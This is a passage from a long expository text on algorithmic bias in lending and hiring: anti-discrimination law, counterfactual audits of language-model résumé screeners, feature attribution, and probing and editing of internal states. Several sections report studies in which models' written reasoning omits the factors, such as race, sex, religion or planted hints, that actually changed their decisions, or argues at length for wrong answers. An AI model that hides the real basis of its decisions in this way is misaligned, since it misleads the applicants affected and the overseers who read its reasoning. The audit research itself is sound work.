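In the lender's example, the trait raised risk, so deleting it lowered the average score of the people who had it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found the same pattern in 79,251 real loans from 2019. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. A lender that priced risk correctly would earn about the same from each group. This platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, which should have made Black and male borrowers slightly more profitable.

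The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same features, without race or sex. The model underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and overestimated how often women did. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but using them would have been illegal. It would also have reduced approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. The model's AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the errors.

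Yang and Dobbie's remedy would probably make these errors larger. In the lender's example, people with the trait have an average true score of 28. Deletion gives them 21.6, and the remedy gives them 18 because it also removes what the model had recovered through $X$. Being a woman is associated with lower risk, so deletion overstates women's risk, and the remedy would overstate it further. A lender that may not use sex has to choose between weights that are not influenced by sex and scores that are right on average for women. The principle that saved women money in *Manhart*, by barring the use of a true average, costs them money here.

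### The input fallacy

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that regulators cannot secure fair lending by controlling a model's inputs, whether they exclude protected characteristics, exclude proxies for them as well, or allow only features on an approved list.

Gillis built a simulated lender from mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected, with more than 40 variables for each borrower. She trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers to predict default. The model did not use race as an input but still predicted higher risks for minority applicants than for white ones. Its predictions also varied more than those of a simple regression on four variables. Gillis argues that this finer sorting of borrowers can turn small differences between groups into larger differences in the interest they pay.

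Gillis simulated the defaults by modelling which applications the original lenders had rejected, then scaling the results to match published default rates. The simulated defaults therefore include any bias in those lenders' decisions. Gillis warns against reading the figures as real-world findings, and they don't show how large the racial gap would be at an actual lender.

The argument against the other two policies depends less on the simulation. Deleting proxies requires a definition of a proxy, and Gillis argues that a combination of ordinary variables can reveal a trait better than a classic proxy such as zip code. An approved list would probably contain income and credit scores, which already differ by race. It could also shut out people without usable credit records. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one that a standard model couldn't score.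 Credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so a lender that looks at rent may find good borrowers whom others miss. Gillis cites a lender whose model, according to the CFPB, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and gave them average interest rates that were 16% lower.

Gillis proposes that regulators instead run a lender's model on a set of borrowers and examine the prices it produces, for instance by comparing similar borrowers from different groups. The proposal covers even disparate treatment, which courts have traditionally judged without looking at unequal outcomes.

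That last step is the hardest to accept, because equal outcomes can hide deliberate sorting by race, as they did at the bank that balanced its offers between white and Black areas. Inputs also matter in practice, since deleting race in the New York test changed who would be released. Bartlett and colleagues, who test features one at a time, object that judging a model by predictive accuracy alone conflicts with long-standing American discrimination law. Yang and Dobbie likewise think the law requires people to control which inputs a model uses.

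The law has also changed since Gillis wrote. In 2022, a lender with unexplained racial gaps could expect a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the 2026 credit rule, a regulator who measured the same gaps would still need evidence of intent, and a race column in the training data is among the clearest such evidence.

### Whether the remedy works for machine learning

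Gillis agrees with Yang and Dobbie that deleting a forbidden feature is not enough, but they disagree about whether fixing race at its average works outside simple regressions. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, points out that many machine-learning methods limit how many features a model uses or how heavily it can weight them. When features overlap, small chance differences in the training data can determine which ones the model uses. One version may give race a large weight, while another gives it none and relies on zip code. Fixing race at its average removes its influence from the first version but leaves the second unchanged.

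Yang and Dobbie had already answered an earlier form of this objection. They suggest subtracting from each feature the part that race predicts, then training the algorithm on what is left. In the lender's example, that means subtracting 0.8 from $X$ for people with the trait and 0.2 for everyone else. The model again learns a weight of 10, and both groups now average 15 points.

But this changes individual scores. A borrower with both the feature and the trait scores $15 + 10 \times 0.2 = 17$, while one with the feature but not the trait scores $15 + 10 \times 0.8 = 23$. The lender has to know each applicant's group to do the subtraction, and people who differ only in the trait get different scores. The original remedy avoided both problems. Training on white people only would avoid them too, but with the drawbacks seen in New York.

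### Is it legal to use race to remove race?

All these methods use race at some stage, so someone could challenge them as racial discrimination. Yang and Dobbie defend theirs by pointing out that although race affects the weights during training, two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their race. They add that courts do not apply strict scrutiny every time a government handles information about race. Governments collect it in censuses, for example, and police use it in descriptions of suspects.

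Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, think courts are likely to treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. They rely on *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. A lender that sets a lower cut-off for Black applicants does much the same thing. Good intentions don't help, since in *Parents Involved* (2007) the Court rejected a Seattle plan that used race as a tiebreaker to keep schools integrated.

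Ho and Xiang concede that methods that use race only in training look better legally, but they question whether these methods would survive strict scrutiny if a court applied it. They imagine a technology company whose model scores applicants higher for taking optional computer science courses. Minority students took fewer of these courses because they felt unwelcome, so for them the number taken is a poor predictor of later performance. A model given each applicant's race could adjust for this, and might be both fairer and more accurate. A challenger could therefore argue that a model that doesn't use race in scoring is poorly tailored to its aim, even though an agency that did use race in scoring would also be in legal trouble.

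As a solution, they cite government contracting cases in which the Court has let public bodies use race to remedy their own past discrimination. The public body needs strong evidence of that discrimination and must match the size of the remedy to it.

Pauline Kim, one of the two law professors who answered the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a court should first ask whether a method discriminates at all, and require a special justification only if it does. An employer that advertises more widely to attract minority applicants is thinking about race, but courts have not treated that as discrimination against anyone. Kim puts some changes to a model in the same category, such as collecting better data on a group that the training data underrepresent, or choosing a different target.

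Kim also questions whether a white applicant would have lost anything they were entitled to. Building a model involves many choices, and equally good models may give the same person different results, so there is no single correct model whose results anyone was entitled to. In the lender's example, a borrower with neither the trait nor the feature gets 4 points if the lender deletes the trait and 10 under the remedy. On Kim's view, that borrower can't complain merely because the lender might have used the first model. The reply is that the lender chose the second model for a reason connected with race, although it did so before anyone applied, unlike the city in *Ricci*. Kim treats models that use applicants' race when scoring them as a separate and harder case.

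### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

All three works appeared before *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023). That decision ruled out the argument that race is acceptable as one factor among many, which Ho and Xiang had already thought unlikely to succeed for algorithms. It left some room for their alternative, since the Court still recognised a compelling aim in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. To defend a model on that basis, however, an agency would have to prove that it had broken the law, which few will want to do.

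The decision does not settle whether Yang and Dobbie's remedy is lawful. Harvard considered each applicant's own race when deciding whom to admit, while the remedy scores applicants without using their own race. *Skrmetti* helps the remedy's defenders because the majority found no sex classification where changing a patient's sex would not change the result. Likewise, changing an applicant's race would not change their score under the remedy.

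Voting cases suggest the opposite. Using race to draw a district map can trigger strict scrutiny, even though the finished map contains no racial data, and *Callais* bars challengers from using race in their alternative maps. A court that took the same view of models could object to the use of race in training, even though the finished model does not take race as an input. None of these cases involved a statistical model, and the question remains open.

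Private companies face more specific rules. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race. Unlike fixing race at one value for everyone, subtracting each racial group's average from a feature comes very close to such an adjustment, because it compares people with others of their own race.

Lenders generally can't ask about race except for mortgages, so they would have to train the model on estimates of it. The 2026 credit rule's provision on proxies also creates a risk because it covers attempts to help a group as well as to harm one. A regulator might say that a lender which cut the weight on $X$ from 22 to 10 did so to help Black applicants. The lender could answer that it was removing the influence of race, regardless of who gained. That answer would be more convincing if the lender had applied the same correction to every protected characteristic,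 even where this made a minority group's scores worse.

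## What can be learned without opening the model?

An employer that buys a résumé screener usually can't delete features from it, because the vendor keeps the model secret. But anyone who can send it an application can run a *counterfactual test* by changing something in the application, sending it again and comparing the answers. An outsider can also use tools that assign each input a share of the model's output, or ask a language model to explain its decision.

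### The but-for question

A counterfactual test resembles the question the Supreme Court asked in *Manhart* and *Bostock*, which was whether the employer would have treated a person differently if their sex had been different. In *Bostock*, a Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. The Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference, and it doesn't matter that something else contributed too.

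Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that these two people differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. He would have compared the gay man with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. As in *Skrmetti*, the judges disagreed about what to hold fixed.

An auditor can give a model two versions of a case that differ only in the person's sex, whereas a judge can only estimate how a human manager would have treated someone of the other sex. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had a language model write 70 scenarios, ranging from granting parole to approving a refund, in which a "yes" is good for the person described. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions. In another version, they gave an age and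 a name and left the model to infer race and gender.

The *discrimination score* measures how much a trait shifts the log-odds of a "yes", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, relative to those for a 60-year-old white man. If he has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means that someone with the trait has a 73% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and was less favourable to people over 60. When names replaced the explicit demographic labels, the advantages for non-white and non-binary people shrank, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the differences, though later research found that such instructions can fail in realistic hiring prompts.

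### How to audit a résumé screener

Résumés rarely state race, so most audits of screeners change only the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way. They took about 6,000 American job advertisements and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They gave each model one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

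Most pairs get the same answer twice, which gives no information about whom the model favours. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the white applicant gets a "yes", $c$ the number in which only the Black applicant does, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The gap is $(b-c)/n$. If race made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too lopsided for that:

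$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443 among 24,024 pairs. The gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names, and $\chi^2$ was about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the gap $g$ it must detect and on the share $d$ of pairs that split. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect. Solving it for $n$ gives

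$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{d}{g^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level.

| Share of pairs that split | Pairs needed for a 0.5-point gap | For a 1-point gap | For a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,400 | 2,400 | 590 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 12% | 37,700 | 9,400 | 2,400 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. The auditor won't know in advance how often pairs will split, but can estimate it partway through. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, show that researchers in clinical trials can use this estimate to adjust the sample size without raising the risk of a false alarm, provided they don't look at which way the pairs split. They also note that an exact test cannot reach significance with five or fewer split pairs.

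These calculations limit what can be concluded from the finding that Gemma 3 12B, on average, did not rely on race in mortgage decisions. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs in that study received different decisions within the pair, so the result would have been significant only if at least 17 of those 22 had favored the same race, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. The study could have missed a smaller gap, and a gap of half a percentage point would affect 500 decisions in every 100,000.

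### What the audits found in recent models

The table gives results from Gao and colleagues for the nine models released in 2025 and 2026. A negative gap favours Black names.

| Model | Only the white applicant got a "yes" | Only the Black applicant got a "yes" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
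| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

None of the nine models favoured white names. After correction for the number of models tested, the preference for Black names remained statistically significant in DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen, Gemma and GLM. The clear gender gaps all favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased reversed the older pattern, but they did not test this. Title VII also protects white applicants and men, so an employer couldn't defend any of these gaps on the grounds that it favours Black applicants or women.

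GPT-5.4-mini has almost no gap, but 1,775 of its pairs (7.4%) split. If race caused those splits, the fact that they balanced out would be no defence. Under *Bostock*, an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine has discriminated twice. But the splits might also have come from particular names, or from chance.

### When nothing has changed

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently when asked again. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in models that make medical decisions. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times without changing anything. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who changed patients' race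 and saw 8.7% of the main model's decisions change would therefore have no evidence of bias.

That result wouldn't be evidence of fairness either. Let $p$ be the chance of a "yes" under one name and $q$ the chance under another. The chance that the two answers differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\right] + (p-q)^2.$$

Half the part in brackets is the disagreement from randomness alone. If $p$ is 50% and $q$ is 60%, randomness makes 49% of the pairs split, and discrimination raises this to only 50%. A count of changed answers would almost completely hide a ten-point difference in people's chances. McNemar's test is much better at finding such a difference because it compares the number of splits in each direction.

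An auditor can try to remove the randomness by setting the model's *temperature*, the parameter that controls it, to zero. This worked for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they reached through an outside service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and used outside services, so chance may explain some of GPT-5.4-mini's split pairs. An auditor could check by sending identical applications twice and by swapping one white name for another.

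The same problem affects a rejected applicant who resubmits their résumé under a different name and gets a "yes". They have run the but-for test on their own case, but they would have to run each version many times to show that the name made the difference.

### The choice of cue

A name-swap audit tests how a model responds to names, but other signals of the same trait may have different effects. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the gender and ethnic group each version suggested. The women's versions had a female name, a title such as "Mrs.", the pronouns "she/her" and words such as "empathetic", while the men's had words such as "decisive". Five older language models estimated a salary for each version, and all five gave the men's versions higher salaries, by 1% to 2.8%.

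Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, it invited women to interview 1.85 points more often than men, but in this study it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. An auditor who ran only one of these tests and assumed the result applied to the other decision would get the direction of the bias wrong.

Keita and colleagues then used the same descriptive words for men and women on 300 résumés, to isolate the effect of the name, title and pronouns. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

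*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled users' race and gender through first names, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and race also through dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises the results from 14.8 million prompts, reporting that different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

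The form of the question matters too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants made about as much difference as the demographic cues did. A company should therefore test its own prompt and form of decision, since a published audit of the same model may not apply.

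### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that the but-for question, as auditors usually ask it, rests on a mistake about what sex and race are. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they criticise causal diagrams that treat sex as a trait that exists on its own and causes other things, such as someone's choice of career. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in our society, and a trait stripped of all of them would not explain why sex discrimination is wrong.

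Suppose an auditor wants to change the sex of an applicant who captained a women's rugby team. If the auditor changes only the name, the résumé describes a man who captained a women's team. If the auditor also changes the team to a men's team, the model may respond to what people think of men's and women's rugby. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that no further fact settles which version changes "only sex".

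Some causal definitions allow the other features to change along with the first. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that scores programmers heavily on years of experience and hardly at all on their university subject. Changing only the subject on a résumé barely affects the score. But someone who had studied a different subject would probably have started programming later, so changing the subject and its consequences could affect the score a lot. Allowing such changes solves the rugby team problem if the team is a consequence of sex. It doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that such features are not merely consequences.

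One reply is that an audit can change what a decision-maker sees without changing anybody's sex. Greiner and Rubin (2011) therefore proposed studying the effect of *perceived* traits. When an employer sees only a document, an auditor can change the name on it. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, suggest treating race as a collection of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can change one at a time.

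Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that swapping a description tests whether the model responds to those words. They say it isn't a counterfactual about the person. On this reading, the objection doesn't threaten the finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred white names. But someone still has to decide which words count as signals of race or sex. If a model sets higher pay for "decisive" applicants than for "empathetic" ones, the test can measure the effect but can't show whether it is sex discrimination. That depends on how closely the words are tied to sex and on whether the job needs decisiveness, as in the earlier disputes about proxies.

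The objection therefore matters most when an audit finds no effect. A model that ignores names may still penalise mentions of women's rugby, so a name-swap audit alone can't show that the model ignores sex.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

A counterfactual test requires the auditor to choose what to change. *Feature attribution* instead gives every input a number that is supposed to measure how much it contributed to the output. The best-known version uses *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

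Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when we know only the features in a set $S$. We add the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. The result can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For $n$ features in a set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

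The values add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate $v(S)$ when some features are missing. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and a second feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$. Both are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and both are 1 for the person in question. The *interventional* convention fills in a missing feature by drawing it at random from the whole population. The *conditional* convention draws it only from people who match this person on the known features.

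| What we know | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional convention, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 whether we learn it first or second, and learning $x_2$ never changes the expected output. So $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional convention, whichever feature we learn first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

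Now let $x_1$ be living in South and $x_2$ being Black, in a city where everyone in South is Black and everyone in North is white. The model reads only the address. The interventional convention assigns race no credit, which agrees with the definition of reliance but fails to reveal that address is a perfect stand-in for race. The conditional convention assigns race half the credit, although the model doesn't use race as an input, and would do so even if address mattered for some reason unrelated to race.

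Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right convention depends on whether someone wants to know about the model or about patterns in the world. The interventional convention suits questions about the model, but it requires running the model on a white resident of South. The training data included no such person, so the model's output may be arbitrary. A report that "race contributed 0.25" therefore means little unless it includes the convention used.

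### What attribution can and can't detect

Even when people agree on a convention, an attribution may not answer their question. Suppose a model estimates default risk from debt alone, its average estimate is 10%, and its estimate for one borrower is 20%. Debt is the only feature, so its Shapley value must be 10 percentage points. That value is the same whether the estimate rises steadily with debt or peaks at a level slightly below the borrower's. In the first case, paying off a little debt would lower the borrower's estimate, but in the second it would raise it.

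Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to every attribution method that, like Shapley values, has two properties. The features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and each feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for the individual models. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a small change in a feature would raise the output, or whether the model is sensitive to that feature at all.

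The theorem shows that the methods can fail, but they may still work on some models in use. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly with the relevant changes, in effect a counterfactual test.

Attribution tools did better in tests on lending models. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford compared tools from seven companies with open-source ones in *Machine Learning Explainability and Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified features that had affected a rejection, but performance varied, and no tool was best for every purpose. Dropping the features that a tool linked to a racial gap was a less effective way to reduce it than using software to search for alternative models.

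In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions expose bias in models that detect hate speech. For each online comment, they replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They then checked whether 16 versions of attribution methods gave the original identity word more weight in the comments where the swap changed the prediction most.

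One of the best-performing attribution methods, *occlusion*, deletes a word and measures the change in output, so it is already close to a counterfactual test. But averaging attributions over many comments did not reliably show which of several models was fairest. A developer can also train a model so that attributions make a sensitive word look unimportant when it isn't.

Wang and colleagues used word swaps as the standard for judging the attributions. An auditor who already knows which words to swap can test them directly, so attribution is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that replaces each word of a prompt in turn with similar words, samples many answers and measures how much the answers change. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the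 person's name. The paper gives only a few illustrations, so the method's error rate is unknown, but an auditor could follow up a surprising word with a proper counterfactual test.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A rejected applicant could read this reasoning, but it is another output of the model and can leave out things that affected the decision.

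Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned religion when religion changed a loan decision. They also ran this kind of test on hiring, and called a factor unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. By that standard, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had an unmentioned preference for applicants with Black-sounding names. Most of the effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

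The models differed greatly in how much they mentioned. One factor related to race came up in 6% of GPT-4.1's responses to the original applications and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. These mentions don't establish what Grok relied on, though. In loan cases, its responses often noted an applicant's background and then described it as irrelevant.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on biases they had introduced themselves. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants without saying so. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases and always got the direction right. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would probably have missed them.

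Experiments with planted hints show similar omissions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which prompts steered models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

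Readers can't rely on spotting prejudice in a model's written reasoning either. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified 27,308 pieces of reasoning from five models and found that explicit statements of gender bias were only one of several things associated with biased answers. Some of the reasoning was logically sound but still ended in a biased answer.

Researchers can test a model's stated reason instead of trusting it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small language models quiz questions with a short profile of each possible answer. The models had to choose an answer and state what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and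 asked again.

In one group of three models, supplying the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile, so the stated reason seemed to matter. The result did not hold in a second group, or in the first group when it had six options instead of four. Rastogi found that with six options, even an irrelevant sentence shifted choices toward a profile more when the model had criticized that profile than when it had not mentioned it.

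A lender could check its refusal letters the same way. If the stated reason for a refusal is that the applicant has been in their job for only six months, the lender can change this to six years in the application and run the model again. The lender should also try an irrelevant change of similar length in the same part of the application, because any edit there might change the model's output.

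## What does looking inside the model add?

A test from outside covers only the changes someone thinks to try. A developer, or anyone using a model whose files are public, can also examine the numbers that make up its internal states. If they can read a trait from those numbers, the model encodes it. To test whether the model relies on the trait, they can alter the numbers and see whether the answer changes. Both methods can produce *false positives*, where the model seems to rely on a trait but doesn't, and *false negatives*, where the method misses a trait the model relies on.

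### Reading a trait with a probe

To build a probe for race, an auditor runs the model on applications from people whose race the auditor knows, and records the model's internal states at one layer. The auditor then trains a small classifier to predict race from those states, without changing the model. If the classifier predicts race well for new applications, the states encode race.

One team of researchers trained neural networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and found that probes could read patients' race from the networks' final internal states. They concluded that such networks are likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the probe results.

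Suppose the loan model's final state has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its score is $10h_1$. If $h_2$ is high for Black applicants and low for white applicants, a probe can predict race from the state almost perfectly, even though the score doesn't depend on $h_2$. The probe would work just as well on a model whose score is $10h_1 + 2h_2$, which does depend on $h_2$. If $h_1$ also differs by race, perhaps because it tracks income, nobody can cleanly separate the information about race from the information the lender needs.

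Glocker and colleagues compare probing a model for race to a medical test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". A failed probe rules out that the model relies on race, but a successful one doesn't establish that it does. Using about 310,000 X-rays from two public collections, they probed disease models and two networks that had learned nothing about disease, one with random weights and one trained only on ordinary photographs. If a probe can predict race even from these two networks, its success on a disease model is no evidence that the model uses race to detect disease.

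### Erasing a trait

An auditor can learn more by removing the trait from the internal states and watching what the model does. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed a way to do this for linear classifiers. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a trait $Z$ exactly when every group has the same average state $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0].$$

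LEACE makes the smallest linear edit that achieves this:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the trait, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The edit subtracts the result from the original state.

The researchers tried it on BERT, an older language model from Google, using parts of speech as the trait. Earlier work had found that probes read parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but erasing them did the most damage in layer 11, near the end. The layer where a trait is easiest to read may not be the one where it matters most.

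Almost any edit makes a model somewhat worse, so Belrose and colleagues also removed random directions as a control. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, this left the error in predicting text at 0.69 bits per byte. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer raised it to 1.73. An older erasure method, which removes more than it needs to, raised it to 3.24, so an auditor who used that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

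They then erased gender from BERT's representations of short professional biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's occupation. The edit reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their occupation from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The new classifier reproduced much of the bias in some other way, even though no linear probe could predict gender from the edited representations.

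### Taking a state apart

Erasure requires someone to name the trait and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large stock of components, using only a few at a time:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ measures how active component $i$ is for the input $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A person can guess what a component represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

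In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these components to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance $m$ would change if each component $a$ were zero, $m(x \mid a=0) - m(x)$, and keep the components that matter most.
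2. Have a person judge whether each one is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant components to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 components irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

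| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Unlike the BERT classifier, this one didn't start using gender again when the researchers retrained it, even though gender still predicted every answer in the training data. This may be because SHIFT removes components from many places in the model, while the BERT edit changed only the last layer. The two experiments also used different models and measures.

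This is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on gender, and that people can sometimes recognise the components responsible. However, the researchers already knew that gender was the problem when they judged the components. An auditor examining a new loan model might not know what to look for. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the internal states unexplained, and a trait could affect the output through that part. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with more specialised autoencoders, which found further components that mattered and raised occupation accuracy by another 1.7%.

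### Editing race and gender in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a language model not to discriminate stops working when the prompt looks more like one a real employer would write. They gave models an instruction not to discriminate and real résumés with the names changed to suggest race and gender. With a bare prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points for each of four open models.

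They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Claude, the researchers used an older version in that test because the newer one rejected almost everyone. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. They were about as large when the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

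Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal states of the open models. For each layer and each trait, they:

1. averaged the states for two groups, such as inputs that suggested white people and inputs that suggested Black people;
2. took the difference between the averages, rescaled it and called the resulting direction $u$;
3. found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction;
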